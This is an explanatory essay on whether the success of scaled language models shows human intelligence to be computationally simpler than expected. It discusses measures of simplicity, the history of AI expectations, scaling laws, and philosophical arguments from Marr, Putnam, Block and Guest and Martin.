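# Is human intelligence computationally simpler than expected? What the success of scaled neural networks does and does not show

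## The claim and six meanings of "simple"

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of human writing. They now write essays, hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, tasks that many researchers once thought would require elaborate, purpose-built systems. The method for building these models is short to describe, and much of their progress has come from applying nearly the same method at a larger scale. Some scientists and philosophers conclude that human intelligence rests on simpler computation than most of their colleagues had assumed. Others answer that the complexity is still there, in the trained program, the brain, the evolution that shaped the brain, or the culture that produced the training text. The dispute spans computer science, psychology, neuroscience and philosophy, and much of it depends on what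 "simple" means.

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who designed the Wolfram Language, wrote in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023) that composing an essay "turns out to be a 'computationally shallower' problem than we thought". He reasoned that computers had not suddenly become vastly more powerful, so the task must have been easier than it looked. He extended the point to human language in general and to the patterns of thinking behind it.

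### Neural networks, training and scaling

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called a weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. In symbols, it computes f(w · x + b), where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and b the constant. One common f leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. With this f, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and constant −1 outputs 1 for inputs 3 and 4, because 6 − 4 − 1 = 1. For inputs 1 and 4 it outputs 0, because 2 − 4 − 1 is negative.

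The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. The network's adjustable numbers are its parameters, and engineers don't pick their values. Nearly all parameters are connection weights, so researchers use "parameter" and "weight" almost interchangeably. Wolfram's example networks use 17 units to tell which of three points in a plane is nearest, 2,190 to read handwritten digits and 60,650 to tell cats from dogs. GPT-3, the network underneath the first version of ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters.

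Training sets the network's weights. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains how a language model learns to predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers start the network with random weights. The network processes a passage and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of one bit and a probability of 1/1,024 gives ten. The average penalty over the passage is the loss. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly, and goes on to more text. Wolfram compares the process to water running down a mountain, which may settle in a high lake and never reach the lowest valley. For ChatGPT, people then rated the network's answers,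 a second network learned to predict the ratings, and engineers used those predictions to adjust the first.

Scaling means improving such a system by adding parameters, data and computing power while the method stays largely the same. The gains have been regular enough that Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, credit measured formulas called scaling laws with letting engineers predict them. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Better methods, as well as size, may have contributed to this acceleration.

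In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a single Python file of about 200 lines that trains and runs a miniature language model with 4,192 parameters (*MicroGPT Demystifying LLMs*). *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes the note at the top: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." But Karpathy's nanochat, a fuller system with a web page for chatting, has about 8,000 lines, and Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, says that training it to hold an almost coherent conversation costs about $100 in rented computing. The largest systems take far more engineering, but in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes their many techniques as mostly ways of harnessing one "much simpler" process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

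### The argument in four steps

The inference from these machines to people runs as follows.

1. A simple recipe, scaled up, now does tasks that people thought needed elaborate machinery.
2. So simple means are enough for those tasks.
3. People do the tasks by means that are similar, or at least no more complex.
4. So human intelligence is simpler than expected.

The evidence that a simple recipe does such tasks (step 1) is strong, and it has grown since Wolfram wrote about essays. Cognitive scientists long argued that human thought needs a system of symbols and rules, because people can produce endlessly many new thoughts and build the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that neural networks now show similar abilities. Critics of this step mostly object to how much of intelligence it covers. Tenenbaum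 (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, holds that "there is far more to intelligence than language" and points to young children as the evidence. On that view, a machine could master every written task and still be unable to do much of what a toddler does.

One objection to step 2, the move from a simple recipe to simple means, is that training may build something complicated. In *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, the blogger Neuroskeptic (2026) calls an explanation deflationary if it reveals a thing to be simpler than it first appears. The explanation of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, is deflationary because the program kept up a conversation by repeating what people typed with minor changes in wording. Neuroskeptic argues that researchers who have examined the inside of modern models have found no such trick, and that the models are as complex as they seem. The whole recipe for a system can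 fit in a 200-line file even if nobody can summarise the trained system in 200 lines.

Most of the controversy concerns the comparison with people (step 3). In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI does not think or reason as humans do. Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, takes the other side in the Mindscape podcast episode *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), drawing on the methods that cognitive scientists use on human subjects. Wolfram's view is somewhere in between. He thinks it quite likely that people and networks generate language in similar ways but learn it differently, with the brain probably learning much more efficiently. Finding that networks resemble people on a few tasks would not show that both use the same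 simple solution, because a task with a simple solution may also have a complicated one, and evolution need not have found the simple one.

In the conclusion (step 4), "simpler than expected" depends on whose expectations are meant, and expectations about difficulty have often been wrong. The magazine *Philosophy Now* recalls that the pioneers of AI research at MIT were struck to find calculus problems relatively easy for a computer. A reader might also accept the conclusion on evidence that doesn't come from machines. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, the psychologist Jessica Cantlon draws on studies of animals, children and brains, as well as machine learning, to argue that small increases in processing power are enough to explain the major advances in human intelligence over evolution.

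### Six measures of simplicity

Philosophers distinguished senses of "simple" long before the present dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* separates elegance, the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, from parsimony, the number of kinds of thing the theory postulates. Computer science adds another sense, the resources a computation uses. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues against the common assumption that efficiency has little philosophical importance once we know a problem is computable. Six measures of simplicity matter for human intelligence, and for each one Wolfram gives GPT-3's figure or the means to work it out.

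| Measure | Definition | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Computing steps that must come one after another, however many run side by side | About 400 layers for each token |
| Number of mechanisms | Distinct ways of processing information | One learning rule; two main kinds of processing, repeated through 96 blocks |
| Description length | Bits in the shortest full specification | Unknown; the list of 175 billion weights sets a rough ceiling |
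| Data needed | Experience required to learn the task | A few hundred billion words |
| Cost of learning | Computing required to turn that experience into a working system | Very roughly 3 × 10²² steps |
| Operations | Total computing steps required to do the task once | At least 175 billion for each token |

The figure for the computation used in learning comes from a rule of thumb. Each forward pass uses every weight about once, so a network with n weights needs about n steps per token. GPT-3's training text contained roughly as many words as the network has weights, so learning took about n × n steps. That is roughly 175 billion times as many as producing a single token takes.

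Adding 1,024 numbers shows the difference between the number of operations in a computation and its depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence. The sum takes 1,023 additions however the work is arranged. One person does them one after another, but a large enough team can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. GPT-3 works like the team, performing on average more than 400 million calculations in parallel at each of its roughly 400 steps. Depth also depends on how the task is defined. Each token GPT-3 produces becomes part of the input for the next, so a 1,000-token essay takes 1,000 forward passes in sequence, or about 400,000 steps. Wolfram's "shallower" therefore describes producing a single word better than producing a whole essay.

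Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* formally defines description length as the number of 1s and 0s needed to specify a program that reproduces the thing in question, and notes that this has little to do with how hard the program is to run. A string of a million 1s has a very short description, barely longer than the number 1,000,000. The first million digits of π look patternless, yet a program of a few lines can print them. The simplest such programs take a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of digits, so printing a million digits takes on the order of a trillion steps. By contrast, almost no table of a million random digits has a description much shorter than the table itself, which takes up about 400 kilobytes at 3.3 bits per digit. Looking up a digit in the table takes only one step.

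A very short program may take a very long time to run, as Aaronson notes in Plus' *Information is sophistication*, and theorists have proposed measures that account for this. The physicist Charles Bennett's logical depth is roughly the time that the shortest program for a thing needs to run. (It differs from depth in the table above, which counts only steps that must follow one another.) By this measure the digits of π are more complex than the random table, the reverse of their ranking by description length. Bennett wanted to distinguish a system merely capable of complex behaviour from one in which that behaviour has occurred. A speaker interviewed by Web of Stories describes another measure, effective complexity, which counts only the description of a thing's regularities. By that measure random digits are simple, while the plot of a novel may be very complex.

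A trained network is hard to place on this scale. Wolfram suggests that eight bits per weight or less may be precise enough, and at eight bits GPT-3's weights fill 175 gigabytes, while a training program like Karpathy's fills a few kilobytes. The program also needs the training text, but with that text and the same starting point a computer can in principle regenerate the weights exactly. *tufazip* (He, 2026) uses this to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia with a network of 163 million parameters that keeps learning as it works through the file. The unpacking program repeats the same learning, so the compressed file doesn't need to include the learned weights. The complete package, including a small set of starting weights, takes up 105.39 million bytes, while the learned weights alone would take up 163 million at one byte each. Repeating the learning makes unpacking take more computing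 time.

A system with a longer description does not necessarily have more mechanisms. A table of random entries has one mechanism, lookup, however long it is. A spelling corrector of a few dozen lines may have several. It may split text into words, check each against a dictionary, measure how far a misspelling is from real words, and rank the candidates by how common they are.

Wolfram's experiment with brackets shows that a neural network can need a lot of data to learn a short rule. To check that every opening bracket in a sequence is properly closed, a person can keep a count, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The count must never fall below zero and must end at zero. Wolfram trained a small network of about 400,000 weights on correct sequences, and its learning settled down only after some 10 million examples. Even then, in one case where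 a closing bracket was impossible, the network gave it a probability of 15%. Someone who is told the rule needs no examples, so the amount of data required depends on both the learner and the task. *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025) estimates how much data a model needs to match human language ability. It assumes that current models already do so and that their error falls as the size of the dataset raised to the power −0.1. Under these assumptions, current models use about a trillion tokens. If the exponent were −0.15, 100 million would be enough, which is closer to the amount a person learns from.

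A skill can be easy to describe, easy to use and fully determined by a single example, yet still be infeasible to learn by search. Decoding a cipher with a 128-bit key is one such skill. The key is short, and anyone who has it can decode a message in an instant. One long message together with its encrypted form usually contains enough information to identify the key. But if the cipher has no weakness, the only way to find the key is to try the possibilities, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ of them.

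People who call intelligence simple often have different measures in mind. Wolfram's remark about essays concerns computational depth, so it is consistent with the 175 billion operations that go into every token. Pachocki's "much simpler" process is a short recipe, though the network it produces can be arbitrarily intricate. Cantlon's proposal concerns the number of mechanisms. She explains the human advantage by greater processing power, without any ability that other animals lack, so on her account the number of mechanisms stays small while the amount of computation increases.

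## What researchers expected intelligence to need, and how scaling surprised them

Researchers never agreed on how complicated intelligence would turn out to be. Some of the best-known figures in AI thought a mind needed many different parts, or an enormous store of knowledge that people would have to write down by hand. Others, starting with Alan Turing in 1950, thought a fairly short learning program and a good education might be enough.

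### Expectations of complexity

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that intelligence comes from the "vast diversity" of the mind's methods. In the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, he asks what magical trick makes people intelligent and answers, "The trick is that there is no trick." In his view, evolution supplied many imperfect methods, including machinery that dates back to fish and reptiles. Each person develops more, and language and culture pass on those of earlier generations. The methods compete and negotiate, so few decisions depend on any one of them. Minsky thought people are reliable enough to go a whole lifetime without putting a fork in an eye or mistaking a window for a door because when one method fails, another takes over. In *Examining the Society of Mind*, Push Singh stresses that Minsky wasn't looking for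 a universal method of inference or a unifying mathematical theory from which everything else would follow.

Minsky's expectation is more about how many mechanisms a working mind has than about how it acquires them. He thought that people acquire many of their methods after birth, which is compatible with a simple learning process building a complicated mind.

Douglas Lenat expected machines to need a great deal of knowledge before they could learn well, and he spent decades acting on that expectation. His early learning programs made discoveries for a while and then stalled. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) argued that people learn at the edge of what they already know, so a program that knows very little learns very slowly. He saw two ways to give a machine enough knowledge to start learning well. Engineers could work out all the instincts and drives of a newborn, build them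 into a machine with a body, and raise it for years. Or they could write down the tens of millions of facts, rules of thumb and stories that everybody knows.

Lenat and Mary Shepherd began the second project, Cyc, in 1984. Its entries were facts too obvious to appear in textbooks, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Cyc also had about two dozen specialised methods of inference, because Lenat did not want to rely on one general procedure. In 1989 it held about half a million entries. Lenat expected it to have a hundred times as many by the end of 1994, and to learn mostly by itself from online texts after that.

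That did not happen on schedule. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, counted roughly a million hand-made statements after a person-century of work. He had not relied on machine learning from the start because he thought that it and language understanding "would probably never scale up" without a base of common sense. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", a reader knows at once that "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Lenat thought that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases. Today's language models resolve such pronouns routinely, having learned to by predicting text. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the project's total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years over 40 years, and finds no evidence that it produced general intelligence.

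Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, looked for the key to intelligence in self-reference. His book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) describes "strange loops", in which a system comes to represent itself. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, recalls that he and many other young readers concluded from it that AI would depend on such loops. The physicist Roger Penrose also considered self-reference central, but he thought that no computer program could think. Hofstadter believed that machines could match people in principle, but computers seemed to him hopelessly rigid, since a single typing error could ruin a program. He expected it would take hundreds of years to make them behave anything like a human mind.

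### Expectations of simplicity

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. He cited estimates that the brain stores between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, favoured the lower end, and supposed that most of this storage holds visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if playing the game well took more than 10⁹ binary digits, at least against a blind opponent. That is about 125 megabytes, or half his figure for the 11th edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

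Turing then worked out what it would take to write such a program by hand. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would write about 1.1 billion digits, provided that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". As a faster method, he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. He didn't rule out a more complicated child machine with a complete system of logic built in. He also predicted that the machine's teacher would be largely ignorant of what happened inside it.

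Turing's idea of a child machine has held up better than his estimate of a billion binary digits of storage. GPT-3's weights, at eight bits each, take up 1,400 times that much. This does not prove the estimate wrong, because a large program's success shows only that its storage is enough for the task, and a much smaller program might do as well.

The early connectionists also expected the starting machinery to be simple. They held that thinking arises in networks of simple units that learn from experience, the idea behind today's language models. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), the journalist Robert Wright describes encountering this idea in Geoffrey Hinton's work. Like most people in AI in 1983, Wright had assumed that someone would have to deliberately build the connection between words and their meanings into a machine. Hinton's approach left the machine to form the connection itself.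 The connectionists could not yet show that this would work for language as a whole. According to *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024), the basic algorithms existed in the 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, with bigger datasets and faster parallel hardware.

### What the scaling laws measured

By the late 2010s researchers could test how far a fixed method would go with more resources. A scaling law is usually a power law, meaning that each doubling of a resource multiplies the error by the same factor. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. For models with plenty of text to learn from, their formula is

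L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and L is the loss in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits. At 1.5 billion parameters the formula gives a loss of 2.30 units, or 3.3 bits. That is the loss of a model that gives the correct next token a probability of about one in ten. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which is 0.95, and the probability rises to about one in nine.

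These gains are steady, but by the same formula, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The corresponding exponent for computing power is 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power, even if engineers split it optimally between model size and training. The trend also has to flatten eventually, because the loss cannot reach zero.

The shape of a network mattered much less than its size. Kaplan and colleagues compared a wide model of six layers with a narrower one of 48 layers and about as many parameters, and their losses differed by no more than 3%. This was an awkward result for anyone who expected progress to depend on clever internal design. It covered only variations of the transformer, one type of network, so it does not show that design is irrelevant.

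Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most new computing power for larger models. With ten times the computing power, their formulas gave 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. Ten times the computing power would then allow about 3.2 times as much of each.

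They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and normally shrinks towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, and their estimates for shorter training came from partway through long runs. A model stopped partway has a higher loss than one whose schedule was planned to end at that point. This made short training look worse than it was, which distorted the estimated trade-off between text and size. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with a floor:

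L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for limited size, and the third is for limited training.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla with the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size.

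| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla did better than all three larger models across a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. This result led to a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers now often train a small model on far more text than the rule suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a partial reconstruction of the data, also questions the precision of one of the three estimates. But the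 comparison with Gopher did not depend on that estimate alone, and it showed that much of the benefit of scaling comes from the amount of text, most of it written by people.

### GPT-3 and what followed

A falling loss interests people outside engineering mainly because it brings new abilities. Before 2020, researchers usually got a language model to do a particular task by training it on general text and then adjusting its weights on thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, skipped the second step. They put a description of the task, and usually between 10 and 100 worked examples, into GPT-3's input, and the model continued the text with no change to its weights.

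On TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The 71.2% score was the highest so far for a system answering without documents to consult, including systems specially trained for the task. GPT-3 could also unscramble words, add and subtract three-digit numbers, and use a made-up word in a sentence after seeing its definition once. It did poorly on some reading-comprehension tests and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues checked whether the test questions had appeared in the training text. They found that this overlap had little effect on most of the tests, and they left out or marked the results that looked doubtful.

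GPT-3 used largely the same method as GPT-2, released the year before, but at a larger scale. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, the model had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text instead of 40. Participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from scaling, and several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

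It did continue. Aaronson wrote in September 2026 that AI systems now surpass the majority of people at most intellectual tasks where success can be clearly judged, and can discuss Gödel's theorem, self-reference and themselves better than most people can. He adds that no one ever had to build self-reference into the networks, the hardware or the training. He sets aside two possible exceptions. Developers do tell a model about its identity and role, but he thinks it would behave intelligently without this. A model also takes its own earlier output as input, which he regards as ordinary feedback. On this evidence, it was a mistake to think that engineers would have to design strange loops to build AI. Self-reference may still matter to intelligence, because the networks could have developed some form of it in training.

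### Who was surprised

The best record of expert opinion just before ChatGPT is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey that Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran in May and June 2022. (NLP, natural language processing, is the field that builds programs to handle human language.) Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaled-up versions of established techniques, with resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve in practice any important problem in the field. That claim is a strong form of what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the "Bitter Lesson", that general methods using more computing work best in the long run. On average, respondents had guessed that 47% would agree, the largest gap between guess and answer in the survey. Half of respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax, would be necessary for some important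 problems, and 51% thought the same of strong assumptions built in by experts.

So these researchers greatly overestimated how many of their peers believed scale would be enough. The survey may not represent the whole field, because its 327 respondents were about 5% of those eligible, nearly three quarters worked in universities, and researchers in Asia were underrepresented. Someone could also reject the claim that scaling would solve "any important problem" and still expect it to solve most of them, and 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were a significant step towards artificial general intelligence. Later events have not proved the 17% right on every point, because current models also rely on training in problem-solving that was not standard in 2022. The expectation that engineers would need to supply linguistic structure has fared worse, since the leading models work without engineers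 supplying it.

Hofstadter's change of mind is better known. He had sharply criticised earlier language models, but in a podcast interview released in June 2023 he said that his "whole intellectual edifice" was collapsing. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reported the interview. He was most surprised that the networks were feed-forward, meaning that signals never loop back within a single pass. He said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network, and he called himself naive for having doubted it. More relevant to the question of simplicity, he said this made him feel that the human mind may be "not so mysterious and complex and impenetrably complex as I imagined" when he wrote his books.

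Hofstadter made this remark tentatively and did not argue for it in detail. The remark also leaves out the loop through a model's own output. His admiration had limits too. In a July 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, he examined GPT-4's explanation, written in his voice, of why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He called it "a travesty from top to bottom" and said it gave a highly misleading impression of him.

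Two years later he had not gone back to his old view. In John Horgan's interview *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (2025), he said he was still very frightened, now by AI as a whole. He recalled an essay from about 1993 called "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether humanity's artificial successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the date in the title to 2093, and by 2025 he was wondering about 2033. The first change cut 400 years from his timetable long before large language models existed, so those models cannot be the whole reason for his reversal. In the 2023 interview he also mentioned Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated Garry Kasparov, and the later programs that beat the best Go players.

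Some people say they were not surprised. A guest in a World Science Festival conversation "certainly wasn't blown away" by ChatGPT, and thought it had always been obvious that more data would improve models but would not be enough for general intelligence. Others kept to their earlier programme. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) described language models as producing plausible answers that are not always correct, with gaps in their reasoning. They proposed combining them with a system like Cyc, which can show every step of a deduction and where each fact came from. After Lenat's death that year, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done". Their claim about weak reasoning is weaker now than it was in 2023. Their point about being able to check each step has held up better,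 because a model's answers can improve without its workings becoming easier to inspect.

### Surprise about machines and surprise about minds

How much we can learn about human intelligence from these surprises depends on what each person had expected. Lenat thought that a machine could not acquire common sense by statistical learning until people had given it a large stock of knowledge by hand. This was a claim about engineering, so a working machine was enough to disprove it. His underlying idea, that learning at a human level takes a human amount of knowledge, may still be right, because language models absorb a great deal of knowledge in training. Scaling overturned his view of how a machine could get that knowledge.

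Minsky's claim was about people, so a machine that works differently cannot directly refute it. But at least for the jobs they do, language models are a counterexample to one argument for it, that minds must have many specialised mechanisms because nothing simpler could do the job. People who believe his claim because of evidence from brain injuries or child development have much less reason to give it up.

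The scaling laws don't settle the matter either. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims that often go under one name. The weak claim is that error falls as a power law when computing increases. Experiments can test this, but it isn't a claim about thought. The strong claim is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that it can't be tested in its present form because it doesn't specify in advance which abilities will appear or when. Some apparent leaps in ability also disappear when researchers change how they score the answers. If a test counts a long sum as wrong unless every digit is right, steady improvement on individual digits can look like a sudden jump.

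Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that scaling laws predict how accurately a model will predict new text of the kind it trained on, whereas AI research originally set out to simulate intelligent behaviour. Predicting text and simulating intelligent behaviour overlap because text on the internet records people arguing, calculating and remembering, so a model that predicts it better also gets better at modelling the products of human thought. But a model can do this without copying the thinking that produced the text.

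Melanie Mitchell said on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could get AI to where it is now. But she argues that AI does not think as humans do. Hofstadter was just as surprised and came away with a humbler view of the human mind. They disagree about whether a network's success is evidence about how people think, and the scaling results alone cannot settle the question.

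## What a machine's success shows about human thinking

If a program does a task with a million operations, then a million are enough, though a better program might need fewer. Computer scientists call this an upper bound. It doesn't show how many operations a person uses, or what kind.

The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 with one addition, one multiplication and one division. A pupil who doesn't know the formula can reach the same total, 5,050, with 99 additions. A calculator that uses the formula proves that the task is easy, but the pupil is still doing it the long way. A teacher couldn't tell from right answers alone which method someone used, but she could ask for the sum from 1 to 1,000, which would take the pupil about ten times as long and would hardly slow down anyone who knew the formula.

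In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (described in Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The formula and the 99 additions solve the same problem by different procedures. Step 3 of the argument, that people work by means similar to a machine's or at least no more complex, is about procedure. But when a machine's answers match people's, this mostly shows that both solve the same problem.

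### One function, many mechanisms

A function is multiply realisable if systems that work in different ways can all perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the idea in philosophy of mind to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1967 to argue against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. He observed that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, but their nervous systems differ so much that they are unlikely to share a single physical state whenever they feel it. Memory may also be multiply realisable, since people rely on the hippocampus for it and bees on structures called mushroom bodies.

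Scholars disagree about how often different kinds of tissue perform the same function in nature. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an experiment in which researchers rerouted the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see. This seemed to be a clear example, but sceptics reply that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that the hearing area had developed some of the anatomy of a visual area.

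If the sceptics are right, there may be few ways to perform a demanding function, and a machine that really matched people would probably share some of their mechanism. That would support step 3. But a ferret's hearing and visual areas consist of similar tissue grown from the same genes, while a language model has no such biological relation to a brain. Its connection to people is through human text, from which it learned to produce what people would write.

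Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that research comparing networks with brains often leaves room for a fallacy. They reconstruct the reasoning like this:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with the data.
3. So it does what humans do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Guest and Martin think that nobody explicitly believes the first premise about something as complex as the brain. The credible premise is the reverse: if a model does what people do, it will correlate with the data. Inferring a shared mechanism from that correlation is a logical error called affirming the consequent, because a model that works differently could also correlate with the data. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks with identical faces, one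 driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. Both show the right time, but studying the chip would not teach anyone how the gears work.

They also think researchers apply the rule selectively. Some networks that match people at recognising images will label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after changes to the pixels that no person would notice. Researchers usually respond by modifying the network or its training, and seldom conclude that its earlier agreement with people was misleading.

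The charge succeeds against anyone who claims proof. Most scientific reasoning is not deductive, however, and an observation can support a hypothesis without guaranteeing it. Guest and Martin accept that a careful "may" can turn the inference into a probabilistic one. The strength of the support then depends on how likely the match would be if the mechanisms were different. Bayes' rule expresses this as

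odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match with a shared mechanism ÷ chance of a match with a different one)

Matching answers on a task are only weak evidence that people and a language model share a mechanism. Developers train language models to continue human text, and any mechanism that does this well will agree with people on many tests. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of a shared mechanism, which would give matching answers 95% of the time. If a different mechanism would match only 10% of the time, seeing a match should raise the 20% to 70%. If it would match 80% of the time, which is closer to the situation with language models, the 20% should rise only to 23%. A similarity that training did not directly reward, such as the same odd errors or similar internal activity, would be stronger evidence.

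### A machine that converses from a stored table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent. Two people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Suppose that a large team lists every one in which the second speaker's remarks are all sensible, and stores the list on tape. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the questioner replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is over. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its replies is that of the people who wrote the list.

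Block held that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and yet only one be intelligent, because they process information differently. But he thought an intelligent system need not work like a person. He imagined Martians who behave as we do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. So a machine might be intelligent without the human-like thinking that step 3 requires.

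Nobody seriously proposes that people converse by using a lookup table. Someone would have had to record our replies in advance and put them in our brains, and Block notes that the experiments of cognitive psychologists count overwhelmingly against the idea. The table's size is an even greater obstacle. Block considers the objection that, with 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

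The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) made a more detailed estimate in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He limited the questioner to messages of 500 characters, built mostly from the 10,000 most common words, and still counted about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any particle. A table for one turn would not fit even if each entry filled only one cubic Planck length, and a table for an hour of 50 exchanges would need more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries.

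Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a definition of intelligence. That is a fair reply about definitions, but people and real machines also have to be physically small enough to exist. GPT-3's 175 gigabytes of weights are tiny compared with the table Block's machine would need. A system of feasible size that talks sensibly for an hour about anything must therefore work out replies that nobody stored, by using regularities in language and in the subjects people discuss. So neither people nor language models can be pure lookup tables, but many compact procedures remain possible, and the human one is only one of them.

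McDermott also doubts that the table is as trivial as it looks. In principle, someone could produce it automatically from a computer model of a mind, using transformations that replace calculation with storage. Looking up an entry would then be simple only because the calculation was done when the table was made. The table would be an optimised version of the model, and he sees no reason to deny it the mental states we would grant the original.

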